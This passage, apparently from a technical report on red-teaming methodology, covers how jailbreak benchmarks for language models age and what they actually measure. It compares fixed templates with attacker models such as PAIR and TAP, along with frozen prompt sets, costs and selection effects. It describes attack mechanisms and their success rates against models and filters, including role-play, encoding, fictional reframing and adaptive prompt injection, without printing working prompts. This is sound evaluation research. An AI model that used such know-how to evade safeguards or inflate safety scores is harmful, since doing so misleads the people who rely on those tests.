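Testers have to run the overlap while the old attacker still works, which for a hosted model means before the provider retires it. A downloaded model has no such deadline, as long as the testers also keep software that can run it.

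### How public prompts age

A fixed set of prompts has no attacker model to replace, but it can become less reliable for tracking progress once the prompts are public, because they can enter a target model's training data. Developers may include them on purpose, to teach the model to refuse them, or collect them by accident with other web text.

Suppose a model has an ASR of 30% on a public set and its developer trains the next version on half of the prompts. If the ASR on that half falls to zero and nothing else changes, the overall ASR falls to 15%. Someone who reads only the overall score would conclude that the new version is twice as safe. A tester who had kept the other half private would find that the ASR on that half was still 30%.

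In the "purple" experiment, an extreme case of this, training reduced the ASR of stored suffixes to zero, but a new search still reached 91.3%. Beyer and colleagues describe a less artificial case, the model R2D2, whose developers trained it against GCG. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a model begin its answer with a set phrase of agreement. R2D2 is also fairly resistant to other attacks that aim for such a phrase, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt. Training against one kind of attack can therefore improve the scores for related attacks without protecting the model from others.

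A target may also learn what jailbreaks look like in general. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 seed prompts, sending each request both plainly and inside known types of jailbreak. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks, but it fell for three of the five larger models.

One possible reason is that these models recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained. Maple and colleagues also consider that the models may have misunderstood the altered requests, that the judge may have erred, or that the models really were robust. A tester could check the first explanation by putting harmless requests into the same templates. A model that refuses those too is reacting to the template, and may do much worse on an attack that doesn't look like a jailbreak.

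Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private, partly to stop developers from training on them. This protects the exact wording better than it protects the techniques, because the attacks come from published research and practitioners' reports. A developer could still raise its score by training on other examples of the same techniques.

### How long benchmarks last

Few public benchmarks take precautions against this kind of ageing. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, introduced BenchRisk, a system for rating the reliability of benchmarks that includes a longevity score from 0 to 100. Of the 26 popular benchmarks they assessed, 24 scored 28 or less, including six that scored zero. The other two were AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, which scored 75, and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI,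 which scored 52.

The score comes from a list of ways a benchmark can fail. Reviewers give each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and start by assuming it is certain to happen. A precaution lowers the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark gets points equal to the drop in risk (severity × likelihood). For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which lowers the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points before rescaling. WinoGrande, a public test of language understanding, has no such restriction and gets no points for this item.

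McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores to academic openness rather than careless design. Researchers publish their data so that others can repeat their work, and conferences encourage this, but a published set of fixed prompts is also easy to train on. A developer with a copy of a benchmark's judge could likewise filter out every reply the judge would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score. AILuminate therefore keeps its judge private too.

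BenchRisk measures precautions, not how quickly a benchmark has lost its value. McGregor and colleagues looked for a link between the two in seven benchmarks. Models improved most slowly on the private version of ARC-AGI, as expected, but the researchers say that seven benchmarks are far too few to draw a conclusion. Most of the 26 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or bias, so the results apply to jailbreak prompts only by analogy. Some of the researchers helped create AILuminate, which scored highest.

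### Public prompts against private or reworded ones

A more direct test is to compare a model's results on public prompts with its results on prompts it can't have seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this with ten guardrail models, which screen prompts before they reach the main model. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. The most accurate guardrail overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of those Young wrote.

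That comparison is flawed because the two sets contained different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 private ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would therefore score much better on the public set. Readers can estimate the results for harmful prompts alone from the published figures.

| Guardrail model | All prompts: public | All prompts: private | Harmful prompts: public | Harmful prompts: private |
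|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point fall came almost entirely from the harmless prompts. LlamaGuard caught about as many harmful prompts in one set as in the other. For Qwen3Guard, the gap remains very large.

Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts or similar ones. But the private prompts were also written in a different style, with many framed as business or research requests, and they may have been harder to detect. LlamaGuard's results suggest that they weren't harder for every guardrail, although this is weak evidence because LlamaGuard missed about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Young acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination.

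*GuardNet* (2026) reports that another attack detector made no errors on a test that overlapped with public data, and treats this as evidence of memorisation.

Golchin and Wetter avoided the difference in goals by rewording the public requests. They had GPT-5.1 remove the openly alarming language and move each request to a setting outside the real world, while keeping its purpose and details. They sent both versions to ten models.

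| Source of requests | Average ASR, original wording | Average ASR, reworded once |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Extra attempts can't explain the increase, because each figure comes from one attempt per request. A more lenient definition of success can't explain it either, because replies to the reworded requests had to be unsafe, serve the original purpose and be usable in the real world, while replies to the originals only had to be unsafe. The results still depend heavily on GPT-5.1, which both rewrote the requests and judged the replies.

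The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the models' familiarity with public requests. Moving a request into fiction is a well-known kind of jailbreak and might work just as well on an unpublished request. Golchin and Wetter argue that safety training has taught models to refuse alarming words, which are far more common in public test sets than in real attacks. If so, a low ASR on these sets may be misleading even for a model that never trained on them. A fairer test of ageing would apply the same rewording to old public requests and to new private ones, and compare the increases.

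They also found that many requests in AdvBench are near copies, and removing these left 207 of the original 520. Training on one request may therefore teach a model to refuse several others, so a developer could do well on the set without training on all of it.

### Why a pinned attacker ages too

A pinned attacker is a model whose exact weights and settings the tester records and keeps using. It writes new prompts for every test, so a target can't pass by memorising old ones. Some benchmarks regenerate their prompts for the same reason. But the attacker's prompts still follow patterns that a target can learn. When Chao and colleagues tried PAIR's three strategies separately on Vicuna, role-play alone succeeded on 82 of the 100 seed prompts, compared with 88 for all three together. A developer could greatly reduce that score by training the model to resist role-play, without using any of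 PAIR's prompts.

Developers can also train directly against the attacker. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and the defender became relatively robust to that attacker. If a test uses a pinned attacker that anyone can download, a developer can do much the same by generating thousands of attacks and training its model to refuse them. The next score would then be weak evidence of how the model handles other attackers. Keeping the attacker private makes this harder, but if the tester attacks a hosted model, the provider still receives the prompts.

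A pinned attacker falls behind as its targets become more capable, even if no developer trains against it. For an attacker that scores 40% on MMLU-Pro, the median curve predicts an ASR of 1.1% on a target scoring 85% and 0.5% on one scoring 90%. A test with 100 seed prompts can't distinguish those two targets. These predictions are rough, because the curve fits some targets badly and success rates in the study reached 20% at even larger capability gaps. Even so, once the ASR is close to zero, further progress can barely lower it.

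A score near zero doesn't mean the target is safe from current attackers, who can use newer models and adapt to the target's refusals. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) starts from the premise that single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail on newer models while adaptive attackers remain a credible threat. Testers should therefore replace a pinned attacker model before its scores fall to near zero, with the same one-release overlap they use when a provider withdraws an attacker model.

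### What a rising or falling score supports

The same change in ASR can mean different things depending on what the tester kept constant. The comparisons below assume that the judge, the rule for counting attempts and the target's settings stayed the same.

| Test | Claim that a lower ASR supports | Claim that a higher ASR supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public prompts | The target refuses these prompts more often | The target has become more vulnerable to known attacks |
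| Pinned attacker | The target resists this attacker better | The target has become easier for this attacker to break |
| Updated attacker | The target is harder to break with the attacker now in use | The target is easier to break with the attacker now in use |

With fixed public prompts, a rise in ASR is more informative than a fall. Ageing lowers the ASR, so it can't explain a rise larger than chance would produce. These prompts are therefore useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness. A rise doesn't necessarily mean that the developer weakened the model's refusals, since a more capable target may understand an encoding that its predecessor couldn't read, but the vulnerability is real in either case. A fall supports only a claim about these prompts, unless the ASR also falls on private prompts of the same kind.

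A pinned attacker supports a broader claim, because its prompts are new each time. If its ASR falls steadily over several releases, the target is getting better at resisting an attacker with those abilities and tendencies. To claim that the target is safer in general, the tester needs to see a similar fall with an attacker that the developer hasn't trained against.

An updated attacker gives the best estimate of how exposed the target is now, but its scores alone can't show whether the target has improved. A fall in the scores is good evidence of improvement only if the tester has shown that the new attacker is at least as strong as the old one, for instance by running both on the same target. A general benchmark score isn't enough to show this, as GPT-3.5's result in PAIR demonstrates. A rise may come entirely from the better attacker, but it still matters to someone deciding whether to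 deploy the model, because people outside the laboratory may have access to the same attacker.

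## What each approach finds and what it costs

A test's ASR depends on which weaknesses its prompts reach. Some fixed attacks succeed where PAIR and TAP fail, even though attacker models have a reputation for finding more weaknesses because their prompts vary more. Prompts can vary in ways that make no difference to the target. Fixed templates are cheap to run, but writing them takes skill.

### Three measures of diversity

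The simplest measure compares wording. Let sim(x, y) be the number of words two prompts share, divided by the number of different words in the pair. For *n* attack prompts, the variety of wording is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

W = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

The phrases "the steps to fell a tree" and "the steps for felling a tree" mean the same thing but share four of their eight distinct words, so W is 0.5.

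Variety of mechanism requires the tester to sort the prompts into classes, such as role-play or encoding. If a share pₖ of the prompts belongs to class k, then

M = 1 / Σ pₖ²

is the effective number of mechanisms. Ten role-play templates have an M of 1, however different their stories are, while an even spread over five classes gives an M of 5. Fang and colleagues sort the 30 attacks they rebuilt from published papers into five classes by how each one disguises the request. Of these attacks, 22 either wrap the request in a story or role, or scramble it for the target to reconstruct, so M is only 3.4. A finer classification would give a higher figure.

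The third measure is the share of seed prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If S(v) is the set of seed prompts that variant *v* breaks and P is the full set, this share is

UC = |S(v₁) ∪ S(v₂) ∪ … | / |P|.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) use the term Union Coverage in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* for the number of harmful requests that at least one variant gets answered. This measure bears most directly on safety because it counts what someone willing to try several variants could obtain. Variety of mechanism matters for attacks outside the test, because a model that has resisted many kinds of disguise is more likely to resist a new one than a model that has resisted many versions of the same story. Variety of wording matters for safety only if it increases Union Coverage or variety of mechanism.

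### How much a single setting misses

Papers often report an attack's best setting. To show how typical that result is, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also define a Variant Sensitivity Measure:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is zero if all variants do equally well and close to one if only one works. They tested two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench. For PAIR, they combined its three strategies with one, two or three rounds, always using a single conversation. The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a substitution code by example and then sends the request in that code. Its 36 variants differ in how many letters the code leaves unchanged and how many examples the target receives.

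| Attack and target | Variants | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 0.84 | 43% |

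A rule-based attack can also gain coverage when a tester varies its parameters. Bijection learning, for example, needs no attacker model, and on Llama 3.1 8B its Union Coverage was more than double the best single attack success rate.

PAIR's sensitivity scores partly reflect the number of rounds. Six of the nine variants stopped after one or two rounds and so did worse. The three variants with three rounds had a mean of 59% and a sensitivity of 0.14 on Mistral.

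The gains in coverage may also come from extra attempts. With one round on Mistral, PAIR's strategies succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests. If those successes were independent, the three together would cover 49%, and they covered 48%. With three rounds, the same calculation gives 93%, and they covered 88%. Strategies that exploited different weaknesses should have covered more than the calculated figures. Running one strategy three times might have done about as well, but Maple, Kumar and Tapwal don't report that comparison.

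The bijection results need even more caution. The best variant on Mistral left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was sent in plain text. The six variants that changed no letters together covered 95% of the requests, and the 30 that changed some letters added only the last five percentage points. Most of the coverage may come from the examples around the request or from repeated attempts. Sending each plain request 36 times would show how much the attack adds.

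### Thirty attacks on ten models

Variants of one attack still work in mostly the same way. Fang and colleagues tested a wider range by running their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten targets. They took the requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4o as the judge.

On GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, the attacks had an average ASR of 29.5%. Six of them scored 0%, including TAP and the science-fiction template DeepInception, while one version of the obfuscation attack JAIL-CON scored 94%. A tester who ran only TAP would have found no weakness, although the same software had reached 86% on GPT-4o.

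OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a much lower mean ASR, 9%, and 15 attacks never succeeded against it. But Mousetrap, an attack that has the target reconstruct a disguised request, had an ASR of 82%, and another attack had an ASR of 51%. Since Union Coverage can't be lower than the highest single ASR, it was at least 82% for GPT-OSS-120B and at least 94% for GPT-5.1. Adding more failed attacks to the test would lower the averages without making either model safer.

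The results are less clear on whether feedback helps. Over all ten targets, attacks that revise their prompts using the target's replies had the highest average ASR of the four types of search, at 60.3%. On GPT-4 they averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try random variants. On GPT-5.1 they averaged only 26.8%, compared with 50.9% for random variants. But the 50.9% average covers only five attacks, two of which are versions of JAIL-CON that scored 94% and 90%. The other three averaged 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks with feedback.

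The type of disguise mattered more, and its effect depended on the target. Attacks that presented the request in a structured format, such as code, averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. These averages are rough because the class has only three attacks, but a 63-point gap on the same three is unlikely to be due to chance. Fang and colleagues recommend testing with a small but diverse set of attacks rather than a single representative one.

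Each attack ran with its default settings, including its default number of attempts. The results therefore show what the published attacks can do with those settings, but not which mechanism is strongest for a given number of attempts.

### What gets past filters

Many products use filters in addition to the model's own refusals, and filters may catch one kind of attack more easily than another. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreakRadar*, the final version of the 17-method comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. They tested eight added defences, including a safety reminder in the prompt, a filter for improbable text and several classifiers, among them Meta's small Prompt Guard model. The targets were nine models from 2022 to 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

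| Attack | Source of the prompts | No added defence | Prompt Guard alone | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Role-play template from the internet | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA | Automated search that starts from a template | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Zulu | Translation | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| DrAttack | Substitution of harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| PAIR | Attacker model with feedback | 64% | 56% | 16% |
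| TAP | Attacker model with feedback | 65% | 59% | 19% |

LAA was the strongest attack without added defences but was ineffective against Prompt Guard. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts built from the same few templates are easy to detect because they resemble each other and differ from ordinary messages. PAIR and TAP don't start from such templates, and their prompts read more naturally. DrAttack is the most effective against defences, which shows that an attack can get past filters without the kind of conversation PAIR uses.

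Chu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in February 2024, when OpenAI replaced the model behind the name GPT-3.5 while they were repeating their attacks every two weeks. Success rates fell for all the attacks they tracked except PAIR, and the templates from the internet lost most of their effect.

Some of the requests that succeeded under all eight defences may have succeeded without an attack. Without added defences, plain requests succeeded 42% of the time on average, largely because of six categories, such as political activity, in which at least 78% succeeded. Those categories make up 60 of the 160 requests. Eight defences together would probably also block many harmless messages, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

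### Static disguises and searches on newer models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested recent Anthropic models with both fixed and model-generated attacks, using up to 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks were six well-known ways of disguising a request, including encoding it, splitting it up and framing it as role-play. The model-generated attacks were TAP, PAIR and a one-shot persuasion attack, all run with an attacker model that does not refuse harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

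| Attack | Prompts per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six static disguises | 1 | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One-shot persuasion | 1 | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| PAIR, on part of the requests | Up to 96 | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| TAP | Up to 24 | 8.52% | 5.02% |

An attempt with a static disguise is a single prompt, while an attempt with TAP is a whole search, so the rates exaggerate the difference. Every request was tried with all six disguises. If every static success on Opus 4.8 involved a different request, the disguises together succeeded on 1.0% of requests. TAP's rate is still more than eight times as high, but it used up to four times as many prompts.

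Feedback explains only part of TAP's lead. On Fable 5, about half of its successes came in the first round, when the attacker model had seen no replies and could send only three prompts. That implies a first-round success rate of roughly 2.5%, while the six static disguises succeeded on at most 0.2% of the requests. A capable attacker model can therefore succeed on more requests than old templates do, even without adapting.

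On the later Fable 5.1, one-shot persuasion had a success rate of 7.63%, close to TAP's 8.75%. A tester on a small budget would have learned almost as much about that model's overall vulnerability from one-shot persuasion, which is cheaper. The best attack also depended on the subject of the request. On Opus 4.8, TAP did better than PAIR overall, but PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of the cybersecurity requests and TAP on 11.4%.

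Franco concludes that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models. The evidence supports this for the six disguises tested, which developers have had years to train against. A new fixed attack may do far better. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) reports one that averaged 80.7% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was over 40 points more than the best existing attacks in the comparison, and it used far fewer tokens. It needs no attacker model. Its procedure is fixed, but some of its text comes from the target's own output. A tester who relied on PAIR and TAP could have missed this weakness.

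### Counting the calls

Suppose a tester has 200 seed prompts. Ten templates turn these into 200 × 10 = 2,000 prompts for each target. PAIR, with 30 conversations of three rounds for each seed prompt, sends up to 200 × 30 × 3 = 18,000. Each PAIR prompt also needs one call to the attacker model and one to the judge, which brings the total to as many as 54,000 calls. The template prompts also need one judge call each, so the comparable total for templates is 4,000 calls.

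| Method | Prompts to the target per seed prompt | Prompts to the target in total | All model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rephrasing | 1 | 200 | 600 |
| Ten fixed templates | 10 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| PAIR, N = 30 and K = 3 | Up to 90 | Up to 18,000 | Up to 54,000 |
| TAP, original settings | Up to 340 | Up to 68,000 | Up to 272,000 |

TAP's total is so high because each prompt can involve four calls: one to write it, one to check that it is on topic, one to get the target's response and one to judge that response. The total is calculated for a run in which every prompt passes the topic check.

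The number of prompts a method needs affects which tests get done. Franco abandoned the PAIR test of Fable 5.1 after the first attempt used up the available credit. At 96 prompts per request, a full run could have sent about 750,000 prompts to the target, compared with 46,956 for the six static disguises on each of the earlier models.

Calls also differ in price. Providers usually charge by the token, and the internet templates that Chu and colleagues used averaged more than 670 tokens, compared with 15 for a plain request. PAIR's and TAP's prompts were much shorter, but the attacker model's input also includes the history of its attempts. Time can matter as much as money. PAIR took an average of 701 minutes to process 160 requests on one target and TAP took 772, while filling in a template took almost no time. Those times depend heavily on the speed of the providers' servers.

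The gap widens when a tester has many targets. The 2,000 template prompts can go to every new target unchanged, whereas PAIR has to start a new search each time. Reusing PAIR's prompts would avoid those searches, but the prompts might lose much of their effect. When Chu and colleagues sent prompts that PAIR had written for Vicuna to eight other models, 40% succeeded, the same rate as for plain requests. TAP's prompts did better, at 54%.

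### How much early stopping saves

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, so they rarely use their full allowance on a weak target. If each prompt succeeds independently with probability *p* and the limit is B prompts, the expected number of prompts per seed prompt is

(1 − (1 − p)^B) / p.

With PAIR's limit of 90, the saving shrinks quickly as the target gets stronger:

| Chance of success per prompt | Expected prompts per seed prompt | Expected total for 200 seed prompts |
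|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 60 | 11,900 |
| 0.1% | 86 | 17,200 |

PAIR sends about as many prompts as the ten templates do on the weakest of these targets, and almost the maximum number on the strongest. An adaptive test therefore needs more prompts as models improve, while a template test always uses the same number.

The formula assumes PAIR sends one prompt at a time. Running all 30 conversations in parallel saves time, but even the weakest target then receives at least 6,000 prompts.

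If the tester only wants Union Coverage, a template test can also stop trying templates on a seed prompt once one has worked. But the tester then can't report a success rate for each template or compare two targets on every prompt.

### The labour of writing templates

Call counts leave out the skilled work of writing the templates. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), for example, uses 28 jailbreaks that work as templates and need no language model to construct. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, either for Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, or at the British and American government AI safety institutes. The rest came from academic papers.

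Including labour changes the cost comparison. Suppose a specialist paid $100 an hour takes 40 hours to write ten good templates, and each model call costs one cent. The templates then cost $4,000 to write and $40 to run on each target. PAIR costs up to $540 per target, and we assume it costs nothing to set up. At that maximum, the templates become cheaper overall from the ninth target. If early stopping cuts PAIR's calls by two-thirds, they become cheaper from the 29th. A large laboratory that tests every new version of its models would soon test that many targets, but a small team with one product might never test even nine.

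The balance also depends on how soon developers train against the templates and how long it takes to find and check an attacker model for PAIR.

Language models are also making templates cheaper. Fang and colleagues built a system that turns published attacks into working code without human help. He and Li gave a coding agent a short description of their attack, and it produced five different working versions for about $3 each. A tester can then run any of these versions unchanged on every target. Finding a new mechanism is still expensive.

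### Comparing methods on equal budgets

Extra attempts raise the ASR, so methods need equal budgets to be compared. In *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), an attacker model reached an ASR of 100% on all 36 targets, sending the target a median of 24 prompts per request. The search stopped when its judge marked a reply as a success, and the same judge gave the final score. The figures for rival attacks came from papers that used different judges, budgets and model versions, so Alotaibi and Ahmed present their results as a catalogue rather than a ranking.

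Testers should also compare adaptive attacks with simple repetition. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that independent retries of their attacker model's first step succeeded more often than letting it adapt over several turns. Feedback may help one attacker model on one target but lead another to pursue an approach that fails.

A fair test could give every method 90 prompts per seed prompt. The tester would send the seed prompt unchanged 90 times, send it in each of ten templates nine times, and run PAIR with 30 conversations of three rounds. In a fourth run, PAIR's attacker model would write 90 first prompts without seeing any replies. Comparing the templates with the unchanged prompt would show what the templates add, and comparing PAIR with the fourth run would show what feedback adds. Counting successes after 1, 10, 30 and 90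 prompts would show whether the best method depends on the length of the test.

Two methods that send the target the same number of prompts can differ in cost because some, like PAIR, also run an attacker model. Evaluators should hold the number of prompts to the target constant if they want to know how well it resists an attacker with limited access, and total spending constant if they have to choose a method on a fixed budget. He and Li come close to holding spending constant by adding up the tokens of the attacker, target and judge, including retries. Their main count covers only visible text, not the hidden reasoning that many recent models produce, so they also check it against the provider's usage figures for one target.

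## Generating prompts once and reusing them

PAIR and TAP are expensive mainly because they restart the search for every target. A tester can instead run the search once, against a few models set aside for development, and store the resulting prompts as a frozen prompt set to send unchanged to every target. An attacker model still writes the prompts, but testing a new target costs no more than with templates. However, the scores depend on which models the tester used to develop the prompts and on the rule for choosing which prompts to keep.

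### Building a frozen set

The models that the tester attacks while developing the prompts are called construction models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the attacker model on every seed prompt against several construction models, and collect the attack prompts.
2. Check that each attack prompt still pursues the goal of its seed prompt, then send it several more times to see how reliably it works.
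3. Choose which prompts to keep, using a rule set in advance.
4. Store the finished prompts in a fixed order, with a hash of the file and a record of the attack, models and settings behind each prompt.
5. Send the whole set to every target, with the same judge and the same number of attempts.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built such sets from 200 HarmBench seed prompts. They ran four attacks, including TAP and the persuasion attack PAP, against four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose 500 of the resulting prompts and sent them to ten other models. Testing each new model therefore takes 500 prompts, while a new TAP search with the original settings could send it up to 68,000 for the same seed prompts.

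They also compared rules for choosing the 500. In the table, a rule counts as separating two models if the 95% intervals around the models' scores don't overlap.

| Rule for choosing prompts | Prompts that succeeded | Seed prompts broken | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 66.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Those that broke the most construction models | 81.8% | 66.9% | 32 of 45 |
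| The best for each seed prompt in turn | 73.3% | 85.4% | 38 of 45 |
| A mix of the last two rules | 80.3% | 81.0% | 34 of 45 |

Choosing the most successful prompts gave the highest success rate but was the worst way to compare models, because models get similar scores when nearly every prompt works on nearly every model. This method also favoured seed prompts that were easy to break, so the 500 prompts it selected broke no more of the 200 seed prompts than a random choice did. For most safety tests, choosing the best prompts for each seed prompt in turn seems better.

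Like templates, a frozen set allows a paired comparison of two targets, but it can't adapt to their responses. If a target gives a partial answer, PAIR can generate a prompt requesting the rest, while the next prompt in a frozen set is already fixed. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakBench* that replaying prompts developed on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on how often an attacker could get past a defence.

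That bound can be far too low. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) discusses MetaSecAlign, a prompt injection defence with a reported ASR of 2% on a benchmark's stored attacks. Attacks optimised against such defences consistently got past them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% for defences that did well on stored attacks. The 50% figure is close to a worst case, because it comes from 40 cases already known to be vulnerable and counts only the best attack on each defence.

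### Prompts that worked by luck

A prompt that succeeded once may have done so by chance. Suppose an attacker model writes 1,000 prompts for one construction model. Of these, 100 are strong and succeed 80% of the time, and 900 are weak and succeed 10% of the time. The tester tries each prompt once and keeps those that succeed. On average, that leaves 80 strong prompts and 90 weak ones. When the tester sends these 170 prompts to the same model again, only 43% of them succeed.

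The tester can reduce this selection effect by requiring several successes in a row. If *p* is a prompt's chance of success and the tester requires *k* successes, the expected success rate on replay is

E[p^(k+1)] / E[p^k],

where E is the average over all the prompts that the attacker model wrote.

| Successes required | Strong prompts kept | Weak prompts kept | Success rate on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
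| 1 | 80 | 90 | 43% |
| 2 | 64 | 9 | 71% |
| 3 | 51 | 1 | 79% |

Requiring three successes removes nearly all the weak prompts, but it also discards about half of the strong ones.

Real prompts show the same effect. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took text prompts that had succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. They succeeded about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. Best-of-N tries a long series of random edits, so it probably collects more lucky successes than a short search by an attacker model would.

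In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose storing a prompt only after it has succeeded repeatedly. In their consistency study, a stricter acceptance rule recovered up to 30 points of ASR. Repeated testing filters out prompts that succeeded by chance, but only if the target writes a new reply each time. Repeats are still needed at temperature zero because replies can vary even then. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted models at that setting, the replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

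Selection distorts a comparison most when a tester compares the construction model's original score with another target's score on replay. In the example, a new target exactly as vulnerable as the construction model would look far safer, because it would score 43% against the construction model's 100%. The tester should discard the results used for selection and compare only replay scores.

In one test, JailbreakBench (2024) replayed stored PAIR prompts through a filter that blocks improbable text. PAIR writes fairly natural text, so the filter should have had little effect. The attack success rate stayed at 69% on Vicuna and fell only from 34% to 30% on GPT-4, but on GPT-3.5 it fell from 71% to 17%. Many of the stored prompts may have stopped working on GPT-3.5 for reasons unrelated to the filter, either because they had first succeeded by chance or because OpenAI had changed the model.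 A replay without the filter would help to test this, but Chao and colleagues don't report one.

### Prompts that suit one model better than another

A prompt can work reliably on the model it was built on and still fail on others. The search fits it to one model's refusals, and another model may refuse for different reasons. *Jailbreaking?* (2024) reports results on other models for prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna. Those from GPTFuzzer, an attack that uses a language model to vary handwritten templates, succeeded 91% of the time on GLM-4 and 86% on Qwen 2, but only 14% on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama may well have been safer than the other two, but a tester with only this set couldn't tell how much of the gap came from its safety and how much from its difference from Vicuna.

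Similar models tend to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models in 380 pairings. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and very similar models never showed weak transfer. A fixed prompt set is therefore likely to work best against the models used to build it and others closely related to them.

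Researchers had found this kind of bias before jailbreak tests existed. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used one language model to pick difficult test questions and then gave them to 18 models. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the model that picked the questions, and the ranking of the models depended on which model did the picking.

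Zhang and colleagues checked their jailbreak set for the same bias. They rebuilt it without using any Llama-family models, then without any Gemma-family models, and each time retested two models from the excluded family.

| Target | Family included | Family removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B RR | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

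They found no evidence of significant bias. All four scores fell, as they would with a small bias, but with 500 prompts, changes this small could easily be due to chance. The test was also not very sensitive, because all four scores were close to 0% or 100% and had little room to change. The result is encouraging for sets built on several model families, but it provides little evidence about a set built on a single model.

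The type of attack may matter too. Without selection, PAP's prompts succeeded 69.9% of the time on the ten new models, compared with 52.4% for TAP's. PAP generates its prompts without using any replies, so it can't tailor them to a construction model. That may be why they transferred better, although PAP may simply have been the stronger attack on these models.

### How MLCommons built its benchmark

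The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (October 2026) applies much of this procedure on a large scale. Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 public prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark to 12 models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models, then favoured those that most of the models had answered safely. Two reviewers picked 24 of the top 75 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories, which gave 264 seed prompts.

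The researchers tried various settings for each attack on about 15 other seed prompts, using Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They then applied twelve attacks to the 264 seed prompts, replaced any invalid results with prompts from a similar attack, and tested the resulting prompts on eight open-weight targets. They left one attack out of the results because the judge couldn't handle it.

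The rise in unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65% comes from the other eleven attacks. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller targets, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones.

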